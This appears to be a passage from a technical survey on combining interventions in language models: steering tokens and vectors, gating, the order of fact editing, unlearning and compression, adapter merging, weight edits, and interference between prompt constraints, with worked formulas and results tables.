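*Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* puts the learned part in the model's input instead of its layers. A language model represents each token of the prompt as a vector called an embedding. The method learns a new embedding for each behaviour, such as answering in Spanish, and places it after the user's question. The model's weights stay frozen.

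Training uses the model as its own teacher. The teacher copy receives the question with a written instruction, the student copy receives the question with the new token, and training adjusts the embedding e_b to minimise

KL( P(answer | question, instruction) ‖ P(answer | question, e_b) )

KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, so minimising it trains the token to stand in for the instruction. In a second stage, the researchers freeze the behaviour tokens and train a composition token, which goes between two behaviour tokens. The teacher now sees both written instructions. A penalty keeps the composition token at right angles to the behaviour tokens so it does not become another behaviour.

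The researchers trained the composition token on pairs of 11 behaviours and held out four more (German, title case, a length of 70 to 90 words, and exactly three sentences). Each held-out behaviour had its own trained token but never appeared in a combination during training. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B satisfied every requirement in combinations that included a held-out behaviour.

| Method | Two behaviours | Three behaviours |
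|---|---|---|
| Added steering vectors | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Merged LoRA adapters | 44.8% | 17.6% |
| Written instructions | 71.8% | 54.0% |
| Steering tokens side by side | 62.1% | 33.2% |
| Steering tokens joined by the ordinary word "and" | 66.4% | 47.1% |
| Steering tokens with the composition token | 76.9% | 59.5% |
| The same, plus written instructions | 76.3% | 62.9% |

The benefit of the composition token more than outweighs its overhead, especially with three behaviours, although it was trained only on pairs. Adding a behaviour requires training one new embedding, for which the researchers generated 50,000 examples, but the old tokens and the composition token can stay as they are. This partly answers an objection in *ORBIT*, which groups steering tokens with methods that need retraining whenever the set of behaviours changes.

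Written instructions are the relevant baseline because the added vectors produced broken text. Tokens scored about 5 points higher than instructions on combinations with held-out behaviours and about the same on familiar ones. The advantage also depends on the model. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, tokens alone scored 67.0% on held-out pairs, compared with 67.8% for instructions, and on Gemma3-4B tokens were 2.5 points behind. Using tokens and instructions together was more reliable and raised the Llama score to 76.3%.

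Some of the remaining failures come from the requirements themselves. Instructions, which involve no training on pairs, also fell from 90.7% on the familiar pairs to 71.8% on the unfamiliar ones. German and title case, for example, are awkward to combine because German has its own rule of capitalising nouns. A program can check all 15 behaviours, which include length and letter case, so we don't yet know whether a composition token could combine honesty with a house style.

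### Weights for a task, vectors for a prompt

Other methods keep ordinary steering vectors and learn only how to mix them. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Adapt*, start from five vectors per domain and search for the weights α that suit a task, using 12 examples. For reasoning tasks the five vectors are the Big Five personality traits, and for safety tasks they are concepts such as fairness, refusal and lawfulness. The search maximises

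J(α) = (rise in log-probability of the correct answer, summed over examples the model got wrong) − (penalties on examples it got right)

The penalty is 20 if a right answer becomes wrong and 10 if the model only becomes less confident in it. A set of weights that improves three wrong answers by 2 each but lowers confidence in one right answer therefore scores 6 − 10 = −4, and the search rejects it. Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next weights to try, runs 400 trials per task. A new task needs only 12 examples and a new search, but adding a sixth vector means repeating the search for every task that will use it.

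Across nine tasks and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, mixing improved on the unsteered model by an average of 8.2%. On coding with Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the score from 59.1 to 72.3, while the best single concept vector reached 67.0. On sycophancy with Qwen 2.5 7B, however, the mixture scored 65.9, lower than the 68.4 from a single vector built from the same 12 examples.

Intuition is a poor guide to choosing the weights. The best recipe for reducing social bias relied most on honesty and turned fairness down. The choice of vectors matters too. When Han and colleagues used the safety vectors for reasoning tasks, Llama's score fell from 72.3 without steering to 69.5 on social reasoning, and from 59.6 to 57.6 on arithmetic, even though the search had penalised lost answers.

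Each search is for one task, so the study does not show that a mixture can meet several goals at once. A company could easily adapt the objective by including examples of honesty, tone and harmlessness in the same small set and penalising losses on any of them. But with only 12 examples, each goal would have about four.

*Mixture-of-Steering Vectors (MoSV)* chooses steering vectors separately for each prompt. It clusters differences between activations, derives a vector from each cluster, and trains a small router to pick one or more of them. In a test on 10,615 factual questions, eight vectors raised accuracy from 19.7% to 22.1%, while a single vector for all questions added only 0.3 points. Picking vectors at random lowered accuracy to 17.4%, so a bad router can be worse than no steering. All eight vectors target factual errors in different subject areas, so the test supports choosing the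 right vector but doesn't show that different behaviours can be combined. *FineSteer* first checks whether a prompt needs steering, and mixes vectors only for prompts that do.

### What gates can and cannot separate

Two gated vectors can interfere with each other only when both gates are open. If a company uses an anti-toxicity vector for abusive messages and an honesty vector for factual questions, good gates will usually prevent the two from acting at the same time. But the company's house style applies to every reply, so the style gate is always open and the style vector can interfere with either of the others whenever they act.

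Gating interventions to act on different tokens does not fully separate their effects. MAT-Steer might apply one vector to "harmed" and another to "market", but attention in later layers combines information from both tokens when the model generates its answer.

The hardest case is a single answer that needs two closely related behaviours. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a psychotherapy chatbot, which should be warm without being sycophantic. Steering against sycophancy cut the sycophancy score from 85.0 to 46.0 but also cut warmth from 61.5 to 26.5. The warmth vector alone raised warmth to 66.0, but adding it to the sycophancy vector brought warmth only to 30.0. Summing the vectors' separate effects predicts 31.0, so they barely interact, and nearly all the lost warmth is spillover from the sycophancy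 vector. A gate could remove that spillover only by switching off the vector in the replies that need it. Correcting the overlap by formula raised warmth to 42.0 or 43.0, still well below the unsteered model's 61.5.

When behaviours apply to different inputs, a gate can greatly reduce the side effects of steering. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) tested a gate that steers only when the prompt's activation is close to those of the training examples. Without the gate, strong steering on Llama 3.1 8B scored 68.1 on the target task but only 1.3 and 48.5 on two measures outside it. With the gate, those two scores rose to 47.7 and 61.6, while the target score fell to 63.6. Loosening the gate's distance threshold first strengthened the intended steering, then let it spread to maths problems.

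A gate is also limited by the examples used to build it. In *Reproducing and Stress-Testing Two Approaches to LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026), a similar nearest-neighbour gate opened on 98% of tokens in a fallacy-identification task, so it behaved like constant steering, and every version made both tested models worse. Steering succeeded on a logic task whose examples matched the gate's reference data. However, the successful version also removed a different direction, one for how believable a conclusion sounds, so the matching data may not fully explain the success.

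MAT-Steer has a related weakness. Its penalties close the honesty gate only on examples from the honesty data. On the toxicity data, only the alignment term discourages opening that gate, and nothing discourages it on kinds of input missing from both datasets.

Even a gate that recognises a behaviour well can open too often if the behaviour is rare. *GAPS* (2026) gates each neuron separately, without training, and cut toxicity in a Gemma-3 model from 6.52% to 0.48% at a matched loss of other abilities. It opens a neuron's gate when the activation is more likely to have come from toxic text than from ordinary text, assuming that both are equally common. If an activation is three times as likely in toxic text, this assumption gives a 75% probability of toxicity, and the gate opens. But if only 2% of the company's messages are toxic, the true probability is about 6%, and most of the messages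 that open the gate need no steering.

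## When the order of application changes the result

Correcting a fact in a model and compressing the model both permanently change the same parameters, so the final model can depend on which the developer does first. Gates can stop two steering vectors from interfering by switching each one off where it isn't needed, but no similar mechanism separates a corrected fact from compression.

### Which operations commute

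Two operations commute if swapping them leaves the result the same. Adding fixed steering vectors at one layer commutes, but many other operations on activations do not. A common example is ablation, which removes the part of an activation that lies along an unwanted direction u of length one:

h' = h − (u · h)u

Suppose a developer wants to ablate a sycophancy direction u and add an honesty vector v, where both have length one and their dot product is 0.5. If the developer adds v first, ablation then removes everything along u, including the 0.5 that v contributed. If the developer ablates first, adding v leaves the activation with a component of 0.5 along u.

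Ablating last removes u completely but also removes part of v, so v moves the activation by only 0.75 along its own direction instead of 1. Ablating first keeps all of v but leaves some movement towards sycophancy.

One ablation can also undo another. Suppose two unwanted directions have unit vectors u and w, with a dot product of 0.5. After the developer ablates u, the activation has a component of 0 along u and 1 along w. Ablating w then subtracts w from the activation, which leaves a component of −0.5 along u. Unless the two directions are orthogonal, only the one ablated last is certain to be removed. The result of Gram-Schmidt orthogonalization depends on the order of the vectors for a similar reason.

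Restoring an activation's length does not commute with addition either. If the activation is (3, 0), adding (0, 4) and then restoring the length to 3 gives (1.8, 2.4). Restoring the length first changes nothing, and adding (0, 4) then gives (3, 4).

Fixed weight changes, like fixed vectors, can be added in either order, since W + Δ_1 + Δ_2 is a sum. But editing methods usually calculate each change from the current weights, so Δ_2 depends on whether Δ_1 has already been applied. In the standard picture, the edited matrix is a memory that maps a key k, the activation for a subject such as "France", to a value that leads to the right answer. A simple editor measures the difference between the output for k and its target, then changes the weights along k just enough to remove that difference.

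In a simple example, two keys, k_1 and k_2, have length one and an overlap of 0.5. The output for each key is a single number that starts at 0 and should become 1. The first edit adds k_1, which brings the first output to 1 but also raises the second to 0.5. The second output is then 0.5 short of its target, so the second edit adds 0.5k_2. This brings the second output to exactly 1 but raises the first to 1.25. In the reverse order, the first output ends at 1 and the second at 1.25. Solving for both edits together gives ⅔(k_1 + k_2), which brings both outputs to exactly 1.

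Order can matter even when every operation is an addition, if the developer calculates a later change from a model that an earlier change has already altered. Likewise, a steering vector extracted from an edited model will generally differ from one extracted before the edit.

### Editing, unlearning and compression

Kolbeinsson and colleagues ran the broadest test of order, covering 417 combinations of lasting interventions. Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B, with further tests on Mistral 7B and Yi 1.5 9B. They combined ten methods of three kinds:

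- Three methods edited facts: ordinary fine-tuning, a LoRA adapter, and MEMIT, which extends ROME to many facts at once. Each run made 50 edits, and the results average ten runs.
- Three methods unlearned hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity. Gradient ascent trains the model to make the unwanted text less likely. Gradient difference does the same but also preserves the model's predictions on other text. RMU disturbs the model's activations on the unwanted topics.
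- Four methods compressed the model. Wanda and SparseGPT set a share of the weights to zero, while GPTQ and AWQ store each weight with fewer bits.

They applied every pair in both orders and scored each intervention on its own goal. Two metrics summarise the results. If Y_AB is the score when A comes first and Y_BA the score when B comes first, both on a scale from 0 to 1, then

order-free error = 1 − max(Y_AB, Y_BA)

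order sensitivity = |Y_AB − Y_BA|

The order-free error is how far the better order scores below a perfect score, and the order sensitivity is how much lower the other order scores. The preprint's equation has a minimum where the formula above has a maximum, but the accompanying text describes the better order, and only the maximum fits the published results. For example, LoRA edits combined with gradient ascent have an error of 0.00 and a sensitivity of 1.0, which would be impossible if the error referred to the worse order.

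A developer needs both metrics, because a pair that fails in both orders has low sensitivity to order. Together they also give the two original scores. The table shows these for edit success, the share of edited facts that the model returns correctly. Pairs that include compression either remove a quarter of the weights or use 4 bits per weight.

| Editing method and other intervention | Order-free error | Order sensitivity | Edit success, better order | Edit success, worse order |
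|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT and AWQ | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| MEMIT and Wanda | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Fine-tuning and GPTQ | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| LoRA and GPTQ | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| LoRA and RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| LoRA and gradient difference | 0.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| LoRA and gradient ascent | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Fine-tuning and gradient ascent | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

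Neither metric measures an interaction, because neither compares the pair with a single intervention. An error of 0.42 could mean that GPTQ damages LoRA edits or that the edits were already poor. The other rows suggest damage, since LoRA edits reached 1.00 alongside AWQ and RMU.

Compression generally weakened edits, and stronger compression weakened them more. With quantization, the steepest losses came between 4 bits and 2. The better order depended on the compression method. Editing first worked better with GPTQ, and compressing first worked better with AWQ. Pruning before editing was also usually better, especially for edits made by fine-tuning or LoRA, which disappeared much faster when pruning came afterwards.

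However, these comparisons change more than the order of the two steps. Most compressed models have to be decompressed for editing, so Kolbeinsson and colleagues compressed them again afterwards. These models were therefore compressed twice, while models edited first were compressed only once. Some of the difference may come from the extra compression, or from calculating the edit on weights that compression has already changed.

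Knowledge was harder to remove after compression than before it, so unlearning favoured the opposite order to most editing. The published figures for gradient difference and SparseGPT imply that accuracy on the hazardous questions fell to about 28% when unlearning came first, but only to about 50% when pruning did. Guessing would give 25%. With RMU, the order made a difference of only 2 or 3 points at this level of pruning, but 18 points when the model was compressed with GPTQ instead.

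A company that needs all three kinds of intervention can therefore face conflicting advice about their order. With SparseGPT, the results favour unlearning before compression and, for most editors, editing after it. Combining RMU with any of the three editors produced the least conflict, with edit success changing by at most 0.01 between orders.

These failures often didn't show up on general benchmarks. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, were nearly the same for MEMIT and Wanda in either order, although edit success differed by 0.24. With gradient ascent and LoRA, MMLU accuracy fell to 36% or lower, so a developer would have noticed the damage. But the two orders differed by only 7 points, even though one order kept every edit and the other lost them all.

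The paper also states that order consistently matters little across models for pairs involving unlearning. That fits RMU on Llama but not gradient difference, where edit success differed by 0.40 to 0.67 between orders, so the claim is safer for RMU than for unlearning in general. The results for editing combined with compression varied more between models, so the preferences for GPTQ and AWQ may not carry over to a newer model.

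Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) later compared editing with unlearning in *KnowledgeSmith*, using 13 models with 1 to 123 billion parameters and between 1 and 10,000 training samples. They found LoRA fine-tuning unstable and prone to drift, in line with its poor results with GPTQ. They also found that edits often spread to related facts, particularly when the edited fact concerned a broad concept, while unlearning tended not to spread far enough. This complicates Kolbeinsson and colleagues' suggestion that editing and unlearning combine well partly because edits are precise and concern different subjects from the unlearned material. If a company edits and unlearns facts about the same subject, neither condition may hold. Luo and colleagues applied the two methods separately, so they did not test this.

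### Why long series of edits fail

A company that corrects facts as they change makes many edits in sequence, and each edit after the first starts from a model that earlier edits have altered. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 10,000 edits one at a time on four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Methods that ignore earlier edits typically deteriorated after a few hundred. On Llama 3 8B, both MEMIT and AlphaEdit, a newer method that takes earlier edits into account, had failed by 2,000 edits. The model lost the edited facts and could no longer classify the sentiment of ordinary sentences. Making the same edits in one batch still worked at 10,000.

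The difference comes from what each calculation protects. MEMIT's update for a new fact is

Δ_t = r_t k_tᵀ (k_t k_tᵀ + K_0K_0ᵀ)⁻¹

where r_t is the gap between the current and desired outputs, and K_0 holds the keys of knowledge that the model should keep. The inverse shrinks the update along directions that K_0 uses heavily. Keys from earlier edits are missing from it, so nothing stops a new edit from disturbing them. Each update can also be as large as the first, which means that the total change can grow in proportion to the number of edits.

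Methods that protect earlier edits add their keys to the matrix inside the inverse. That matrix grows with every edit, so the limit on the size of edit t falls roughly as 1/t. The total is then bounded by 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, which grows like 1 + log t. Leaving aside constants that differ between methods, the bound after 10,000 edits is about 10 if the method protects earlier edits and 10,000 if it doesn't. After five edits, the bounds are 2.6 and 5. For a company correcting five unrelated facts, accumulated drift is therefore a small concern, and overlap between the five keys probably matters more. These worst-case limits don't predict when a model will fail.

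The limits also assume that the gaps r_t stay bounded. Once the weights have drifted far enough to distort the model's outputs, the gaps grow, and so do the corrections. This feedback helps explain why a model can take thousands of edits and then collapse quickly. With a history-protecting version of MEMIT, for example, the size of the weights rose sharply around edit 6,000, just as performance fell.

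Liu and colleagues remove the dependence on history by updating two running sums instead of editing the latest weights directly:

A = λ_1 (sum of k_i k_iᵀ over all edits) + λ_2 K_0K_0ᵀ

B = λ_1 (sum of r_i k_iᵀ over all edits)

The weights λ_1 and λ_2 balance new facts against old knowledge, and the edited matrix is always W_0 + BA⁻¹. The method calculates every r_i from the original weights W_0, so neither sum depends on the order of the edits. The result is the same as from a single batch edit, as in the example where ⅔(k_1 + k_2) met both targets.

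With this approach, Qwen3-8B recalled 98.8% of edited facts after 1,000 edits and 91.3% after 10,000, while MMLU accuracy fell from 72.5% to 70.5%. The model gave the new answer to only about half of the reworded questions. A score meant to measure whether unrelated answers stayed the same was only 11.3% after 1,000 edits and 8.8% after 10,000. Strict scoring seems a likelier explanation than a change in most unrelated answers, because MMLU accuracy was stable, but there is no score for the unedited model to confirm this.

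Independence from order has a drawback when a fact changes twice. If a company updates a price from 10 to 12 and later to 15, the formula weights both targets equally and fits a value between them. To avoid this, the company would have to subtract the outdated entry from the sums before adding the new one. The equivalence with batch editing is also exact only for a single layer, or for several layers edited towards independent targets. In methods such as MEMIT, an edit to an early layer changes the keys that later layers receive.

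### Null-space projection and rotation

AlphaEdit also limits the damage from each edit by confining it to directions that existing knowledge does not use. Sugawara and Okada (2026), in *FedAlphaEdit*, describe the construction. The method collects the keys K_0 of facts to preserve, finds the directions in which they barely vary from zero, and builds a projector P_0 that keeps only those directions. Every update then has the form Δ = DP_0 for some matrix D. If P_0K_0 = 0, it follows that

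(W + DP_0)K_0 = WK_0

and the preserved facts give the same output as before.

Suppose a preserved fact has the key (1, 0), a new fact has the key (0.6, 0.8), and the new fact's output needs to rise by 1. Adding (0.6, 0.8) to the weights achieves this but also raises the preserved fact's output by 0.6. A projected update can use only the second coordinate, so it adds (0, 1.25). The new fact's output then rises by 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, and the preserved fact's output does not change.

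The projected update is longer, with length 1.25 instead of 1. The more a new key resembles the preserved ones, the longer the update has to be, and if the key were (1, 0) itself, no projected update could change its output. In practice the null space is also approximate, because the method computes it from a finite sample of keys and has to treat small variation as zero. Each edit therefore slightly alters existing knowledge, and these changes can accumulate. The projector protects only the facts in K_0, so AlphaEdit needs a separate term to protect earlier edits.

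In *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026) observe that adding edits to a weight matrix increases its size and its condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest non-zero stretching factor. When the condition number is high, small changes in the input can cause disproportionate changes in the output. Their method, MOSE, instead multiplies the matrix by a rotation or reflection, which leaves both quantities unchanged. Across three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, they report that MOSE improved editing performance by 12.08% over existing methods and retained 95.73% of general abilities.

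Numerical stability does not guarantee that a model keeps its old knowledge, however. Xu and colleagues illustrate the principle with random orthogonal matrices, which would scramble every output even though they keep the size and condition number constant. MOSE has to protect old facts through its choice of R, which balances the error on new facts against changes to preserved ones. R also cannot change the length of an output, so it can match a new target's direction but not always its length. The order of edits still matters with MOSE, because rotating an object about one axis and then another generally gives a different result from the reverse.

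### Merging changes made separately

Developers can make the order irrelevant by calculating every change from the same original model and then adding the changes together, but the result can still be wrong. In the example with two overlapping keys, separate edits would add k_1 and k_2 at full strength, so both outputs would be 1.5 instead of 1, whereas editing in sequence got one of them right.

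Sugawara and Okada studied a practical version in which several institutions edit a shared model without exchanging their data. Each makes its own AlphaEdit updates, and a server combines them using matrix weights M_i that account for overlap between the institutions' keys. Each institution's update protects existing knowledge, but the merged update does not, because its terms have the form D_iP_0M_i. M_i acts on a preserved key first and can move it into directions that P_0 lets through. The merged update is certain to protect existing knowledge if every M_i commutes with P_0, but this is rarely the case.

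When 5,000 edits to the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL were split among ten institutions, this merge lowered edit success from 97.1% to 79.7% and accuracy on neighbouring facts from 64.4% to 60.2%. About 14% of the update, measured by size, lay outside the protected directions. Simple averaging would preserve the null space, because scalars commute with any matrix, but it would cut each of the ten institutions' edits to a tenth of their strength. In FedAlphaEdit, each institution shares a summary of its keys with the projector already applied. This restored accuracy on neighbouring facts and recovered most of the lost edit success.

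LoRA adapters need similar care. An adapter stores its update as a product BA, where A reads a few directions from the input and B writes a few directions to the output. Summing two full updates gives

W' = W + B_1A_1 + B_2A_2

in either order. Averaging the stored factors before multiplying them gives something else:

½(B_1 + B_2) · ½(A_1 + A_2) = ¼(B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1)

The last two products are cross terms that neither adapter learned. They connect what one adapter reads with what the other writes. Suppose adapter 1 makes the model apologetic in response to complaints, and adapter 2 makes it cautious in response to medical questions. A complaint that activates only adapter 1 would then produce equal amounts of apology and caution.

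The stored factors are also partly arbitrary, because reversing the sign of both B and A leaves BA unchanged. Averaging an adapter's factors with those of a copy that has both signs reversed would therefore give zero, although the two adapters do the same thing. Averaging or adding the full products avoids this problem, as does giving all adapters the same fixed A, in which case only the B matrices need combining.

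These rules apply to adapters trained separately on the same base model. If a developer trains the second adapter with the first already in place, the second is fitted to the model as modified by the first, so reversing the training order will generally produce different adapters.

*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* uses the same arithmetic to build a steering vector out of weights. It fine-tunes one copy of a model towards a behaviour and another towards its opposite, then subtracts one weight change from the other. A developer can add the difference to the model's weights, or subtract it from them, to change behaviours such as sycophancy. Several of these vectors could be applied in any order with the same result, once their values are fixed.

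### Correct sums can still interfere

Even an exact sum of adapters may not combine their abilities. In *Position*, Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained one adapter on who is married to whom and another on where the spouses live, then asked the model where a person's spouse lives. Accuracy stayed below 10% with both adapters, even when the prompt told the model to reason step by step. The team tested models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and combined the adapters either by averaging them or with a router that picks adapters for each token.

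The paper also proves, for a simplified one-layer model, that summing two such adapters cannot answer the combined question. Each adapter responds to the activation pattern of its own kind of question. A question that involves both facts partly matches both patterns, so the model outputs a mixture of the two stored answers instead of using one to look up the other. Adding a third adapter trained directly on the combined relation helped, though less reliably in smaller models and with unfamiliar names. The result concerns chains of facts, so it does not rule out combining a style adapter with an honesty adapter.

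Joint training can also outperform merging when the adapters serve the same task. In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to judge whether replies met six criteria, such as factual correctness. They trained one adapter on single replies and another on pairs of replies. The merged adapter averaged 86.6 out of 100 on single replies, even with the best merging weight for each criterion. One adapter trained on both kinds of data averaged 90.4. The merged adapter also scored slightly lower than the single-reply adapter alone, which averaged 87.9.

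Their explanation is that merging moves every parameter by the same fraction of the distance between the two adapters, whether or not that parameter matters to both. Suppose one task works best with a parameter at 0 and loses accuracy quickly elsewhere, while the other works best at 1 but is nine times less sensitive. An equal merge sets the parameter to 0.5. Joint training on equal amounts of data would set it to about 0.1, close to the sensitive task's best value. But merging may do better when the two datasets are unrelated, because averaging cancels some of the random error in each adapter. An earlier study of judges trained on separately collected data found that merging worked better.

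### Turning merged adapters into steering vectors

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, convert adapters into vectors that a developer can add and remove while the model runs. They start with a merged model in which a strength s_k multiplies each adapter, and measure how the activation h at one layer changes when they raise each strength slightly from zero. For two adapters,

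h(s_1, s_2) ≈ h(0, 0) + s_1 (∂h/∂s_1) + s_2 (∂h/∂s_2)

The derivatives vary with the prompt, so the method averages each one over many prompts to get a fixed steering vector. The approximation omits the terms in s_1² and s_2², which describe how each adapter's effect departs from linear at higher strength. It also omits the term in s_1s_2, which describes how the two adapters interact in the activations.

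They also propose a merging method, HeRD, that adds a small trained matrix R to deal with such interactions:

ΔW = s_1ΔW_1 + s_2ΔW_2 + η s_1s_2R

The extra term disappears if either adapter is off. Training chooses R so that the merged model's change in next-token log-probabilities matches the sum of the changes that each adapter makes alone, apart from rescaling the probabilities to add up to one. A further step sets η, partly to keep the activations close to a linear function of the strengths, which makes the steering vectors more accurate.

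The tests covered three styles (elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic, sophisticated language), alone, in pairs and all together, on three models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. Trained classifiers checked whether each requested style appeared. The table shows the average share of replies in which it did.

| Method | Requested style present |
|---|---|
| Adapters merged with HeRD | 79.9% |
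| Adapters simply summed | 78.2% |
| Adapters merged with TIES | 60.9% |
| Steering vectors derived from HeRD | 46.4% |
| Steering vectors derived from summed adapters | 42.6% |
| Best steering method not based on adapters | 30.3% |
| Standard steering vectors | 27.4% |

Correcting for interactions improved the merged adapters by less than 2 points, so a plain sum already worked well for these styles. TIES, which discards small changes and resolves sign conflicts to reduce interference, did much worse than the sum. It keeps only a fifth of each adapter's values, so it may have removed useful changes more often than conflicting ones.

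The derived vectors scored over 30 points lower than the merged adapters, but the linear approximation is only partly responsible, because the merged adapters acted at every layer and the vectors at only one. The vectors' advantage over other steering methods was 39.3 points on Qwen2.5-VL-3B but 3.3 on Mistral 7B and 0.7 on Gemma-4-E2B, where the difference could be due to chance. Because the averages include single styles, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from better composition and how much from vectors that work better alone. The method also needs a trained adapter for each behaviour, and Kunda and colleagues generated about 10,000 examples per style.

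### Weight edits that act as steering

The conversion can also go the other way, because some weight edits have the same effect as a steering vector. *A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) analysed two edits to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that often repeats itself in reasoning mode until it runs out of tokens. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote one of the edits by inspecting Qwen's weights, without any training. That edit changed 131,072 weights in two layers and raised accuracy on 500 maths problems from 7.9% to 48.1%.

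Syed found that the whole edit comes down to one direction u. In each of the two layers it alters what 64 neurons write to the residual stream:

W' = W − 6uuᵀW

If those neurons would have written 0.1 along u, they now write 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5. The edit is therefore equivalent to adding a steering vector along u with a strength of −6 times what the neurons would have written. Because that strength depends on the input, the edit works like a gate stored in the weights. The neurons wrote 40% to 56% more along u when the model was looping than when it finished its answer, so the edit pushed harder where a stronger correction was needed.

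*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for edits that teach a model a new task. In most runs, the edits added a vector representing the task, and the smallest edits did so through a few MLP neurons that respond only in the right context.

Syed made the second edit by training a small share of the model's weights on its own correct answers. Much of the change fell on four channels whose activations hardly vary between inputs. If a channel's activation is always close to μ, changing its output weights by Δ adds nearly the same vector, μΔ, for every input. Syed tested this on a version of the edit confined to the four channels. Adding three fixed vectors to the original model gave 45.8% accuracy on 96 problems, compared with 42.7% for the edit and 11.5% for the original model alone.

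Syed then combined the GPT-6 Astra edit with a trained edit of 139,750 weights at different strengths. An answer counted only if it was correct and the model finished within 32,768 tokens.

| Edits applied | Finished and correct | Ran out of tokens | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra edit | 52.1% | 32.0% | 21,966 |
| Trained edit, full strength | 45.6% | 16.2% | 7,501 |
| Trained edit, half strength | 46.7% | 42.9% | 16,230 |
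| Both, trained edit at full strength | 49.7% | 0.5% | 4,382 |
| Both, trained edit at half strength | 62.2% | 8.2% | 11,523 |
| Both, trained edit at quarter strength | 59.8% | 20.9% | 17,483 |

At full strength, the trained edit made the model stop so early that it lost the benefit of longer reasoning, and the pair scored slightly below the GPT-6 Astra edit alone. At half strength, the pair beat either edit by at least 10 points. Someone who tested only full-strength edits would have concluded that the two conflict. The token limit also matters, since adding the GPT-6 Astra edit to a smaller trained edit brought no gain when the model had at most 4,096 tokens.

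The trained edit also shows that fixed changes can commute without having additive effects. Syed split a version with 1,398 weights into two parts. Each part alone let the model finish about 60 to 65 of 500 answers, but both together let it finish about 340. The parts can be added in either order with the same result, but the effect appears mainly once their combined strength passes a threshold.

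*Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026) gives a smaller example in which adding a second edit did not help. Shifting a single column of weights away from a direction associated with doubt raised the number of correct answers from 6 to 20 out of 48. Disabling an attention head as well left the score at 20. In a later test with a longer token limit, the column edit gave 28 correct answers at strength 1 and 18 at strength 2.

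Order doesn't affect Syed's combinations, because both edits were fixed before Syed added them together. Training the second edit on a model that already contained the first would have produced different weights. *Self-WSP* (2026) takes this dependence furthest by having a model propose edits to its own weights. Each kept edit changes both how the model solves problems and how it proposes the next edit, so an early edit can affect which later edits the developer gets to test.

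## Combining prompts, steering and decoding guidance

Two requests in the same prompt can interfere with each other, and a prompt can also interfere with a steering vector or decoding guidance.

### Two requests in one prompt

In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can adjust two qualities of a text independently. They chose pairs that a user would expect to be separate: humour and persuasiveness, clarity and politeness, and formality and assertiveness. The prompt specified a level from 0 to 4 for each quality. Three models with 11 to 14 billion parameters wrote arguments, continued stories and turned structured data into prose, with 75 test items per task.

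For each item, a model wrote five texts, one for each level of the target quality. GPT-4.1 compared the texts in pairs and picked the one with more of that quality. Labroo and colleagues ranked the texts by these judgments and correlated the ranking with the requested order. The correlation is 1 for a perfect match and 0.9 if two neighbouring levels are swapped. The researchers then added a request for a second quality, either at one fixed level for all five texts or at a random level for each. The table averages their results over all qualities and tasks.

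| Model | One quality requested | Second quality fixed | Second quality random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

All three models lost some control, but the losses differed greatly. When the second quality was fixed, Qwen's average loss was smaller than the effect of swapping two neighbouring levels. For humour in stories, Llama fell from 0.81 to 0.36 when the prompt also set a level of persuasiveness, while Qwen fell only from 0.92 to 0.90. Labroo and colleagues call this loss of control a fundamental limitation of simple prompting, but it seems to depend heavily on the model, given how little Qwen lost. Size is unlikely to be the main reason, since Gemma did much better than Llama with only about a billion more parameters.

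Interference does not explain every low score. Llama could not control the clarity of its arguments even when the prompt requested nothing else (−0.02), so adding a second request could not have reduced its control. Interference is clearer in Gemma, whose control over clarity in stories fell from 0.92 to 0.35 when the prompt also set a level of politeness, perhaps because polite phrasing makes sentences longer and less direct.

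### Format, persona and urgency

Prompts in software products often combine a required output format, a role for the model and a statement of how much the task matters. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* tested all combinations of three formats (none, JSON or XML), three personas (none, a generic developer or a senior expert) and three levels of urgency (none, a request for care, or an emergency with jobs at stake). It tested five OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 on 164 Python problems with each of the 27 resulting prompts. The score was the percentage of problems for which the model's program passed every test.

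For each of the eight combinations with all three factors active, the study compares the measured score with the sum of the baseline and the three separate effects. The largest shortfall was for GPT-4o-mini with JSON, the expert persona and moderate urgency. The published figures imply that JSON alone raised the score by 5.5 points, moderate urgency raised it by 8.5 and the expert persona lowered it by 2.4. Adding these effects to the baseline of 73.8 gives 85.4, but the measured score was 73.2, an interaction of −12.2.

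The combination therefore eliminated the gains, but the score did not fall much below the baseline. This is still interference, because JSON alone scored 79.3 and moderate urgency alone scored about 82.3.

On GPT-4o-mini, all eight combinations scored below the additive prediction, by 7.6 points on average. One of them, XML with the expert persona and extreme urgency, fell 3.0 points short but still had the highest score of all 27 prompts, 84.8.

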